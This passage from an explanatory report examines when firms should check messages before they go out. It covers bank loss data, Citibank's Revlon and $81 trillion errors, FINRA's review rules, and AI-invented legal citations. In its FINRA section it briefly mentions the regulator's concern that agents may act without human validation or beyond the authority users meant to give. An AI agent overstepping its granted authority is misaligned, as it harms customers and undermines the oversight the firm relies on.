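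Banks must also group losses with a common cause into a single event. Suppose that in one year, a bank's clerks make 1,000 unrelated mistakes, each time promising a customer a €600 refund. The bank loses €600,000, but every loss is below the threshold, so the bank doesn't have to include any of them in its data. If an agent makes the same 1,000 promises because of one faulty instruction, the bank must report a single €600,000 event.

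### What the losses add up to

ORX, an association through which banks and other financial firms share loss data, has the largest collection of these records. Its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) covers 79 banks and draws on a database of 1,292,110 events with total losses of €674 billion, or about €522,000 per event. ORX found that member banks' losses fell to €13.8 billion in 2024, from an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years. In 2025 they lost just over €13 billion in about 62,000 events, according to its *Annual Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Report* (2026). That is about €210,000 per event and nearly 800 events per bank.

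The average for 2025 is less than half the average for the whole database, mainly because the database includes the years after the 2008 financial crisis. In that period, misconduct losses alone often exceeded €20 billion a year, according to ORX's *Global banks report lowest operational risk losses in a decade* (2024).

A few large events can account for a large share of banks' losses in a single year. In 2021 the ten largest losses made up €5.9 billion of a total of €20.3 billion, according to Financial IT's *Operational Risk Gross Losses Reported by Global Banks Continue to Fall* (2022). Those ten averaged €590 million each, while the other 85,575 averaged about €168,000. The average across all events was about €237,000. Over six years, each year's ten largest events accounted for 20% to 40% of that year's losses.

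American data show the same pattern. *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, by Curti and Migueis, covers 38 large US bank holding companies from 2000 to 2017. The average quarterly loss was $183 million per company, but half of the quarterly losses were below $12 million and 75% were below $62 million. Part of this gap exists because the sample mixes very large banks with smaller ones. Still, a bank that estimated its losses from a few typical quarters would probably guess far too low, and so would a firm that estimated L from an agent's first six months.

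The share of operational losses that comes from execution errors varies by bank and period. In 2023, transaction-related losses, such as those from failed processing and accounting errors, came to almost €8 billion, more than half of the total ORX recorded. In Curti and Migueis's sample, execution errors cost $31 billion, only 13% of losses, because failures towards clients and improper business practices cost $180 billion. Among five British banks in 2018, the share ranged from 1% at RBS to 91% at Santander UK, according to Risk.net's *Execution issues dominate UK bank op risk losses*. None of these figures separates wrong messages from other execution errors, so a firm cannot use them to decide how much to budget for errors in correspondence.

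The event counts for the same year also differ between reports. The 2022 report gave 85,585 events for 2021. A year later, ORX's *Fraud drives frequency in operational risk losses* reported 76,620 events for 2022, 16,020 more than in 2021, which implies only 60,600 for 2021. Changes in membership and in how banks report events probably explain the difference.

### Expected and unexpected loss

Banks divide their losses into two parts. Expected loss is the amount a bank loses in an average year, which it can treat as a running cost and cover through fees and interest rates. Unexpected loss is the amount by which losses in a very bad year exceed that average. To survive such a year, the bank needs capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

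Suppose a bank makes 2,000 small errors a year that cost €1,000 each on average, for a total of €2 million. It also has a 1% chance each year of making one error that costs €500 million. Its expected loss is €2 million plus 1% of €500 million, or €7 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 it loses about €2 million, and in the remaining year it loses about €502 million. Charging customers an extra €7 million a year covers the average, but if the large loss comes in the third year, the bank will have collected only €21 million. It also needs about €495 million of capital.

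Under earlier Basel rules, large banks could estimate these amounts with their own models. A typical model draws a random number of losses for one year, draws a size for each, adds them up and repeats this many thousands of times. The average total is the expected loss. The bank then finds the total that losses would exceed in only one year in 1,000 and subtracts the expected loss to get the unexpected loss. Because no bank has 1,000 years of data, the result depends heavily on assumptions about losses larger than any the bank has suffered.

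The current Basel approach uses a formula instead. It starts from the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size calculated from its income and expenses. The bank takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the amount from €1 billion to €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €35 billion arrives at €5.37 billion. It then multiplies this by

ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8),

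where BIC is the €5.37 billion and LC is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the past ten years. If the bank has lost €358 million a year, LC equals BIC, the multiplier is 1 and the bank needs €5.37 billion of capital. If it has lost twice as much, the multiplier is about 1.24 and it needs €6.66 billion. A supervisor may instead fix the multiplier at 1 for every bank in its country, and Curti and Migueis note that the European Union had signalled that it would leave past losses out.

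### Three approvals for a $894 million mistake

Citibank made one of the most expensive clerical errors on record in August 2020. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, set out the facts in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022). Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest.

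The easiest way to do this in the bank's software, Flexcube, was to enter the loan as if Revlon were paying it off completely. That triggered the interest payments. The employee then had to direct the principal, $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that it would not leave the bank. According to the bank's manual, this required entering the account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, but the employee filled in only PRINCIPAL.

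Under Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, a maker entered the transaction, a checker verified it and an approver, in this case a senior manager, gave final consent. All three wrongly believed that one field was enough. "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash," the approver wrote. Flexcube then showed the checker a warning that money would leave the bank, but not how much. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the checker clicked "yes".

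If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. Citibank's reviewers shared the maker's false belief, so their checks were not independent. They would have approved this error however carefully they looked, and so would a fourth colleague with the same belief. Even after the payment, the maker sent the checker screenshots that listed $894 million under "Amount Paid" and noticed nothing wrong.

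The checker found the error at about nine the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's incoming and outgoing payments. That comparison did not require anyone to understand the three fields. Revlon had sent only the money for the interest, so a similar check before the payment left would probably have stopped it.

### How Citibank got to the end of the dispute

Citibank began asking for the money back that afternoon. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. They had good reason to want to keep it, because Revlon was in deep financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

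Under New York law, someone who receives money by mistake usually has to return it. An exception lets a creditor keep money it was owed if it did nothing to cause the mistake and had no notice of it. The trial court applied this exception in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (Furman, 2021) and let the lenders keep the money.

The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had no right to repayment until the loan came due in 2023, and because they had notice of the mistake. The law firm Vinson & Elkins' *Second circuit determines agents mistaken payment of principal to lenders does not* explains that this was "inquiry notice", meaning that the circumstances should have led them to ask questions. Revlon had not given the advance notice that the loan agreement required for early repayment, and Citibank's own statements to the lenders mentioned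 only interest. None of the ten managers had contacted Citibank or Revlon to ask. Citibank settled with all ten that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

Before the appeal succeeded, banks had begun adding "Revlon blocker" clauses to loan agreements, which require lenders to return mistaken payments. These clauses can greatly reduce L, though they don't reduce the error rate. A firm whose agents send quotes could similarly agree with regular customers on how either side may correct an obvious error.

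The repayments also show a limit of the loss data. Banks subtract recovered money from a recorded loss once they receive it, but this does not reduce the error's wider consequences. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) links the Revlon payment to a $400 million fine from a US bank regulator. However, the fine is an imprecise measure of what the payment cost, because the regulator was penalising long-standing weaknesses in Citibank's risk management and controls.

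### The $81 trillion near miss

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, a Financial Times report, traced the error to four payments to an account in Brazil. A check for possible sanctions violations had blocked them in March. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete and didn't.

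A second employee checked the transaction and missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left Citigroup. The bank told Lake that a payment of that size could not have gone through and that its controls would have stopped any funds from leaving.

As with Revlon, comparing balances revealed an error that a reviewer had missed. This time the bank found it early enough to fix because the $81 trillion was an entry between two of its own ledgers. A bank can reverse an internal entry by itself, but recovering a payment requires the recipient's cooperation or a court ruling. Similarly, a firm can delete a wrong quote from its own system, but it can't delete one that a customer has already received.

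An error this large is also easy to stop with an authority limit, a bound on what an employee or agent may agree to. A rule that blocks any payment above $10 billion requires no judgment and works the same way every time. It would not have stopped the $894 million Revlon payment, and a limit low enough to do so could also block legitimate payments by a large bank. To catch that error, the bank needed to compare the amount with what the transaction required.

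### Two policies in one bank

The break-even rate explains why a bank can leave some messages unreviewed while requiring three approvals for a transfer. If an error in a letter about fees costs $30, a $4 check that catches 80% of errors breaks even when about 17% of letters are wrong. If a bank sends 500,000 such letters a year without review and 1% are wrong, the roughly 5,000 errors will cost it $150,000.

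If an error in a large transfer costs $500 million, even a $100 check with the same catch rate breaks even at one error in 4 million transfers. An error rate of one in 100,000 would be excellent for letters, but it is 40 times the rate at which checking transfers becomes worthwhile. A single $500 million loss could also use up a large part of the bank's capital.

### Whether small losses predict large ones

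This division assumes that small errors are harmless apart from their cost. If small errors come from the same careless habits and bad software as large ones, a bank that accepts them may be ignoring evidence that it is at risk of a large error.

Curti and Migueis tested whether past losses predict future ones, using 300,549 losses of at least $20,000. They compared each bank's total loss in a quarter with its losses over the preceding year, allowing for the bank's size, profitability and other financial characteristics. Past losses improved the predictions for all seven types of operational loss and helped to predict unusually bad quarters. The number of past losses was generally a better guide than their average size, probably because one huge loss can distort an average. Past losses also predicted future losses better than the number of problems that Federal Reserve examiners had found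 at the bank.

This is good evidence that frequent losses are a warning sign, but weaker evidence that a bank should pay to prevent every small one. Curti and Migueis think past losses reveal things that are hard to measure directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its appetite for risk. They do not argue that past losses cause later ones. Hiring people to correct $30 errors in letters would reduce small errors, but it would not fix the confusing software behind a $900 million error. The study also left out losses below $20,000, and nearly all wrong letters would fall below that threshold.

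A rise in small losses is not always followed by large ones. In 2022, 38% of the banks in ORX's data had their highest-ever number of frauds by outsiders, yet total losses from such fraud rose by only €100 million. Criminals' methods may explain much of that increase, so the comparison with employees' errors is loose, but it shows that a firm needs to know why a count has risen before it reacts.

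Both of Citigroup's errors happened during unusual tasks, one in a complicated loan exchange and the other on a back-up screen that employees rarely used. A low error rate on everyday payments would have been a poor guide to the risk of either. Near misses are probably a better warning, because they are large errors that somebody happened to catch. Citigroup had 13 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Several former regulators and bank risk managers told the Financial Times that near misses of that size were unusual at US banks, but banks do not have to report them to regulators, so nobody can make a proper comparison.

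A firm can lose the same information about its agents. If a reviewer corrects a disastrous price before the email is sent, the firm has no loss to record, and it may have no record of the error either unless it keeps the original draft.

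## US brokers: approving every message or checking a sample

US brokerage firms have less freedom than most firms to decide which messages a person should check. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires a registered supervisor to approve many messages before customers see them. In July 2026, FINRA proposed letting firms choose which messages need this approval, partly because AI can write more messages than supervisors can read.

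### Counting the recipients

According to FINRA's *Communications with the Public* (2026), its Rule 2210 divides brokers' written messages into three categories:

- Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days.
- Retail communications go to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days.
- Institutional communications go only to institutional investors, such as banks and insurers.

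Retail communications, correspondence and institutional communications must all be fair and balanced, and none may contain false, exaggerated or misleading claims. A principal (a supervisor registered with FINRA, not the person an agent acts for) must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. For correspondence and institutional communications, firms may instead set their own review procedures. They may also supervise a retail communication more flexibly if it appears in an interactive online forum, or if it makes no recommendation and promotes nothing the firm sells.

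Counting recipients makes some economic sense, because one check of a mass mailing protects everyone who receives it. Suppose an error costs $50 per recipient, and a $4 check catches 80% of errors. The check breaks even at an error rate of 10% for an email to one customer, about 0.4% for 26 customers and 0.001% for 10,000.

The number of recipients is a poor guide to how much each customer could lose. If a broker emails one retired client to recommend putting all their savings into a risky fund, the email counts as correspondence, and the firm may let it go out without reviewing it. But a newsletter about the firm's savings accounts needs a principal's approval if it goes to 26 people.

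Agents also make the recipient count harder to apply. FINRA has said that a chatbot's messages can belong to any of the three categories, depending on their nature. If an agent makes the same mistake in its replies to 10,000 customers, it does as much harm as a faulty mass mailing, even though each reply has only one recipient.

### Risk-based review of correspondence

Under FINRA Rule 3110, firms must review letters and emails for complaints, customers' instructions and matters involving money or securities, according to *FINRA Rule 3110(b)(4)*, a summary by Smarsh, which sells message-archiving software. The rule itself, FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, requires a registered principal to conduct these reviews and keep written evidence of them. The principal may delegate parts of the work to unregistered staff but remains responsible for it, according to Smarsh's *FINRA Rule 3110.08*.

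A firm decides how much correspondence to review based on risk, and does not have to read every message before it goes out. According to Smarsh's *FINRA Rule 3110.06*, a firm that lets some correspondence out unread must train its employees in its procedures, document the training and monitor whether employees follow the procedures.

Firms may use keywords to pick out emails for review. Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014) reports that FINRA holds each supervisor responsible if flawed criteria make the review system badly designed. Searching for the keyword "guaranteed" will find many improper promises, but no keyword will find a risk warning that the writer left out.

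FINRA reported that two commenters on the draft rule opposed this flexibility because they thought it would weaken supervision. FINRA kept it, and brokers have worked under the rule since December 2014. The July 2026 proposal would extend much the same approach to messages for larger audiences.

### The proposal to end mandatory approval

Under the proposal, Regulatory Notice 26-14, each firm would write procedures that determine which kinds of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. A firm that didn't review everything in advance would have to provide the same training, documentation and monitoring that Rule 3110 requires for correspondence. It would also have to keep evidence that it followed its procedures and show it to FINRA on request.

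FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider:

- how complex the product is, and how well the firm or its employee knows it
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message, including anyone paid to contribute to it
- whether the message makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services
- whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another outside company
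- whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person
- whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons
- the medium and the method of distribution
- any history of problems with the firm's or the employee's communications

Most of these factors affect either the error rate or the loss per error. An inexperienced writer is more likely to make a mistake, and a mistake in a recommendation can cost a customer more than one in a general article. The list omits the cost of a check and the reviewer's chance of finding an error, which also affect whether review is worthwhile. Firms could consider both, since the list is not exhaustive.

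FINRA gives two main reasons for the change. On social media, it has become hard to distinguish fixed posts, which need approval, from interactive ones, which don't. Whether an AI-written message needs approval depends on how widely the firm distributes it and whether it recommends or promotes anything, so a firm may have to settle both questions for each message. The speed and volume of AI writing make this harder. Commenters also told FINRA that requiring a principal to approve messages fits badly with using AI to review them.

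The standards for message content would not change. Research reports for retail investors would still need approval before use, and a firm could keep approving everything if it found that cheaper or more suitable. FINRA expects firms to save supervisors' time but to pay for new procedures, training and monitoring. It gives no dollar estimate for either and has asked firms for figures.

The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA does not appear to have made a final decision by late November. If FINRA goes ahead, its Board of Governors would usually approve the proposal next, and FINRA would then file it with the SEC. FINRA's *Report on June Meeting* (2026) describes this route for several other proposals.

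The SEC has approved a different change to Rule 2210, which lets brokers show projected performance and target returns. *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, dates the approval to 15 October and calls the change "half right and half sloppy". If FINRA adopts its own proposal too, brokers will be able to make riskier claims in writing and will have more say over which of them a principal checks before they are sent. A careful firm would presumably keep approving projections in advance, since performance data is one of the eight factors.

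### How often approved messages break the rules

Few organisations publish error rates for messages that a person has already checked. FINRA has such figures because brokers must file certain retail communications with it, some before first use and others within 10 business days afterwards. A principal must approve each one before the firm files it. FINRA's staff then review it and tell the firm by letter whether it meets the standards.

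| Filings, 2023 to 2025 | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| All filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| All filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Filed before use by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Fund rankings and comparisons filed before use | 1,315 | 13% |

New firms account for most of the gap between 10% and 24%. They made 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant filings before first use. Without new firms, the noncompliance rate for filings before first use would be about 6%.

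These figures are not error rates for ordinary email. FINRA counts a filing as noncompliant for any violation, even a technical one, so a false claim about returns counts the same as a minor flaw in a footnote. Its staff commonly object to misleading language, inadequate risk disclosure and poor presentation of investment performance. The error rate in the break-even formula, by contrast, includes only errors that would cause a loss.

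The filings are also unrepresentative of brokers' messages in general. Of those made after first use, 150,295 concerned investment companies such as mutual funds, and routine emails about meetings or account details do not appear. A long fund brochure has far more room for error than a two-line email. Only 593 firms filed anything. They averaged 299 filings each, but the median was eight, so a small number of firms produced most of the material.

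The choice of which messages to review can greatly change the error rate a firm finds. DiMauro's *FINRA report* notes that when FINRA reviewed crypto marketing that firms had distributed between July and September 2022, about 70% of it showed "potential substantive violations". That figure would be a poor predictor of errors in letters about savings accounts.

The principals who approved messages at the new firms probably caught less than 31% of the noncompliant drafts. FINRA found that 69% of the messages were noncompliant, so the principals could have caught as many as 31% only if every draft had been noncompliant, and some were presumably fine to begin with. The principals probably didn't know FINRA's standards well enough, in which case reading more carefully would not have helped, just as it would not have helped Citibank's approvers with the Revlon payment.

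Established firms did better, but a 10% noncompliance rate after approval is still surprising. If their principals caught 80% of problems, half of all drafts must have been noncompliant. It seems more likely that principals catch fewer, or that they and FINRA's staff often interpret the rules differently. FINRA doesn't record which filings AI helped to write, so we can't tell from these figures whether an agent would do better or worse than an employee.

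Despite the 13% rate for fund rankings, FINRA wants firms to file these messages after first use instead of before, accepting some errors to avoid delay. Firms must now wait for the staff's review, which averaged 17 business days in 2025 for filings before use. Under the proposal, a faulty ranking could circulate for about five weeks, since the firm would have 10 business days to file it and the average review takes 15. FINRA acknowledges that investors could act on false information in that time. But it found only 176 noncompliant filings of this kind in three years, or about 59 a year, and considers the added risk relatively small.

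### For and against approving everything

Supporters of the proposal think approving every message wastes supervisors' time. ICFDT (2026), which certifies professionals in derivatives markets, objects that the current rule requires supervisors to give a scheduled market commentary as much attention as a solicitation for a complex product. A principal who has to approve 200 routine posts has less time to review one that could ruin a customer financially.

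But ICFDT doubts that firms can apply the factor on writers' qualifications. A supervisor can judge a product's complexity from the product itself, but may have to rely on an outside writer's own claims of expertise. ICFDT expects firms to copy the factor into their manuals and then ignore it. It wants FINRA to give more weight to credentials that an independent body can confirm and withdraw. For AI-written messages, it wants firms to record who validated the text and to assess that person's qualifications. ICFDT issues credentials and admits that it would benefit from such a rule, but its suggestion about records makes sense regardless, because a firm that doesn't record who approved each message can't find out which reviewers miss more errors.

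Collins, in *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, also supports the change but asks how a firm can sort messages by risk without reading them all. If an employee produces many podcasts or AI-generated posts, Collins asks whether the firm must review each one to classify it or whether a documented sample is enough. FINRA did not answer this in the proposal. A firm could avoid part of the problem by restricting what an agent may write about. If the agent can only report the status of orders, the firm knows roughly how risky the messages are before the agent writes them. The firm would still need to check a sample to confirm that the restriction works.

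Investors' lawyers and state regulators have objected most strongly to the change to the separate rule on projections. NASAA (2026), the association of state and provincial securities regulators in North America, told the SEC in March that it would not support the change for retail investors without "better investor protection guardrails incorporated into the text of the rule" (quoted by FindKnowDo). PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, also opposed the change, arguing that projections of future returns are inherently misleading in most circumstances.

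These objections concern what brokers may write, so we can't infer either group's position on mandatory approval from them. NASAA's preference for protections in the rule itself does count against letting firms design their own. In an earlier letter on modernising FINRA's rules, NASAA (2025) warned that AI systems can "hallucinate" and that firms could cause serious unintended harm by using technology they had not properly understood and tested.

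A good economic argument for compulsory approval is that customers bear much of the loss from misleading messages, so a firm that considers only its own costs will check too little. Suppose an error costs a customer $5,000, but only one customer in ten notices and gets the money back from the firm. The firm's average loss is then $500 per error. If a check costs $4 and catches 80% of errors, review saves the firm money only when more than 1% of its messages contain such an error. If the firm also had to bear the customers' losses, review would be worthwhile above 0.1%.

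FINRA answers that firms would remain fully responsible for their messages and could face enforcement action and have to pay to correct their errors. A large enough fine could close the gap, but only if FINRA finds the errors. Mandatory approval is also easier to enforce. An examiner can see whether a principal approved a message, but a firm and its examiner may argue for months about whether the firm's procedures were "reasonably designed".

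A signature is weak evidence that a message was checked well. The filings from new firms all needed a principal's approval, and most still broke the rules. A firm with a poor record should probably keep approving every message and find better reviewers, while one with a good record could probably send routine messages safely without prior approval.

### Supervising the model

Some commenters want firms to supervise the model instead of its individual messages. They argue that it is reasonable for a supervisor to read a message an employee drafted, but that reading one of 10,000 messages a model drafted does almost nothing to control the rest.

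On this view, a firm would test its model before using it, with cases designed to provoke the errors that Rule 2210 forbids, such as misleading performance figures and missing risk warnings. It would then monitor the model's messages and set error levels at which a person must step in. People would still read high-risk messages, including those about complex products, but only a sample of the others. Someone independent of the department using the model would assess it and document its weaknesses for examiners. Banks already do much of this for the models they use in lending and risk management.

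The argument is right about the source of the danger, since one faulty instruction can put an error in every message a model writes about a fund. Correcting that instruction once takes far less work than correcting thousands of drafts.

When errors are very expensive, few firms could test a model enough to justify removing the human reviewer. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent tests that resemble its real work, the firm can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below about 3/*n*. Thirty error-free tests are enough to rule out an error rate above 10%, the break-even rate when an error costs $50. The firm would need about 3,000 error-free tests if an error costs $5,000, and about 300,000 if it costs $500,000. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model.

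Reading individual messages is also more useful than these commenters suggest, if the firm chooses them at random. Suppose a faulty instruction spoils 1% of an agent's 10,000 messages. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad message, and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a 91% chance of noticing the problem. The firm can then fix the instruction, although about 100 customers may already have received a bad message. The same sample has only a 3% chance of including an error that appears once in the 10,000 messages. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a model's common faults, but where a rare error would be expensive, a person still needs to check messages before they go out.

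Firms that use AI to review messages have a second model to supervise. They need to know how many errors it misses, which they can learn only by having people read some of the messages it approved.

### What FINRA expects of firms that use agents

Brokers seem to have used generative AI mainly inside the firm so far. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, lists summarising documents and extracting information from them as the most common use among its members. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, writes that agents have since begun to move from discussion into early practical use. He describes firms exploring agents that converse with people, watch for fraud and execute trades.

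FINRA's main concerns about agents include some that matter for contracts, such as an agent acting without a person validating its decision or exceeding the authority its user meant to give it. Another is that a firm may struggle to reconstruct why an agent sent a particular message if it reached the decision through many steps. Ruppert adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than traditional supervision assumes. A human broker may know without written instructions that a recently widowed client should not receive a cheerful sales email, but a firm can't assume that its agent will.

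FINRA suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to track its actions and how to restrict what it can do. It also suggests logging prompts and outputs, and recording which model version the firm used and when. With those records, a firm that finds one wrong message can search for others from the same version and warn the customers who received them.

These suggestions are not new legal requirements, and following them does not excuse a misleading message. FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system writes them, and its proposal would not change that.

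## Law and consulting firms: one false citation counts as a failure

American courts are less forgiving of lawyers' errors than FINRA is of brokers'. If a lawyer cites one case that does not exist, the judge may impose a fine, make the lawyer pay the other side's costs or even end the client's case, however accurate the other citations are. About 10% of the messages that brokers filed with FINRA after first using them broke its rules, and its staff notified the firms by letter.

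### Why one invented case is enough

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show that the law supports their argument. Citing a decision implies that the lawyer has read it, which is impossible if the decision was invented. A judge who finds an invented decision therefore has reason to doubt the other citations, and somebody has to check them all. Judge Linda Kevins of New York's Supreme Court warned in January 2026 that such errors waste the court's and the other party's time and money, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

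The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

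Most penalties since then have been modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 158 American entries in the database that involved a lawyer and recorded a sum of money. The median was $3,000 and the largest $110,204, including awards of the other side's legal fees.

Fines are only part of the loss. In June 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a lawyer in a Massachusetts insurance dispute had to pay up to $10,000 in costs and could no longer represent the clients. The lawyer therefore also lost any further fees from the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge, who had already ended a case as a sanction, ordered the lawyer to pay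 nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found the false citations.

Damien Charlotin, who runs the database, told AFP that a false citation leaves a lawyer's credibility "in tatters," but that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

One invented case is enough to bring a sanction, so a firm needs to know the chance that a document contains at least one. Suppose an agent gets 99% of citations right and its errors are independent. A brief with 40 citations has a 33% chance of containing at least one false citation. To bring that down to 1%, the agent would have to get no more than about one citation in 4,000 wrong.

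In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often ChatGPT gave false legal citations. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions, each of which had been the default for free users, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference did not match. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 versions were false, compared with 1.23% from the best version, from mid-2024, and 6.57% from GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models have replaced all of these, but an agent with a tenth of the lowest rate would still put at least one false citation in about 5% of briefs with 40 citations.

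### Sullivan & Cromwell's apology

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy court for AI-invented material in an emergency motion. The firm had filed the motion on 9 April for the provisional liquidators of companies in the Prince Group. Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm on the other side, found that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026).

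In a letter dated 18 April, the Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich described the checks that should have prevented this (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Before lawyers could use generative AI, they had to complete two training modules, where they were taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to independently check every citation and answer from an AI program. The firm also had a general procedure for reviewing citations.

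The lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the general review missed both the invented citations and other errors that the firm attributed at least partly to people. The letter does not explain why nobody followed the policy, and it mentions no step that would have stopped the filing until someone confirmed each citation. A training record shows that a lawyer knows the rule, but not that anyone applied it to a particular document.

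A schedule attached to the letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many of the corrections change only a page number or a date; others change quotations or descriptions of what a court decided. The firm also reread its other filings in the case and corrected another 21 paragraphs across five documents. It called these errors clerical or non-substantive and did not believe AI had caused them. The near-zero target applies to invented authorities, not to ordinary slips such as a wrong page number, which get through even at a firm like this one and would hardly have made the news on their own.

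The legal news site Above the Law (2026) argued that nothing replaces having a junior lawyer print the cases and check each citation, and then having a more senior lawyer repeat the check. It admitted this is inefficient but said clients hire Sullivan & Cromwell for perfection. These two checks are more independent than Citibank's three approvals for the Revlon payment, because each lawyer compares the draft with the court's decision instead of relying on a colleague's understanding.

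Dietderich learned of the errors a week after the filing, and the firm sent the court a corrected motion two days later. Litigation exposes errors quickly because the other side has the skill and a strong motive to look for them. It may also have a duty to look. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) reports that in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a party about $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award the opponent its legal fees because the opponent should have noticed that the citations were false. A customer who receives a letter citing an invented law is much less likely to check, so the error may do more harm before anyone finds it.

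### What the database counts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether AI-invented material was a problem in court. By late November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. A decision qualifies only if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed.

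Of the 1,492 American entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction.

Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the decline. But the decline may shrink as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, and only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older.

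The count cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and others prepared with AI. Clio, which sells legal software, compared about 955 American entries with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023 and found one documented incident per 41,000 cases. As Clio acknowledges, this leaves out errors that nobody caught and includes cases in which nobody used AI. The documented rate would be about one in 21,000 AI-assisted cases if people used AI in half of all cases, and about one in 420 if they used it in 1%. If courts noticed only a tenth of the affected cases, the true rate would be ten times the documented one.

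A British tracker of AI hallucinations and fake citations reached 100 entries in October 2026. Of these, 64% concerned people or companies without lawyers and 18% concerned lawyers. Lee, the barrister who keeps the tracker, warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. People without lawyers may use AI more often, or judges may be more likely to mention their AI use.

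### Deloitte's refund

Invented references also cost Deloitte Australia part of its fee for a government report. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. In August a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found serious errors in it. The report credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books that she confirmed did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, as Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*.

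In a letter that the department later released, deputy secretary Rishniw (2025) set out Deloitte's explanation. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. It admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Rishniw complained that Deloitte had at first described the errors as badly transcribed references, without mentioning AI. In an apology that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes".

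Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract value. It maintained that the corrections did not affect any finding or recommendation, and the department agreed that the substance of the review still stood. Rishniw wanted the money back because the final payment was meant for a report that met professional quality standards. The false references also risked undermining the credibility of the analysis. Clients can't easily repeat a consultant's analysis, but they can check whether a cited book exists, so a false reference may be their only evidence of how carefully the firm worked.

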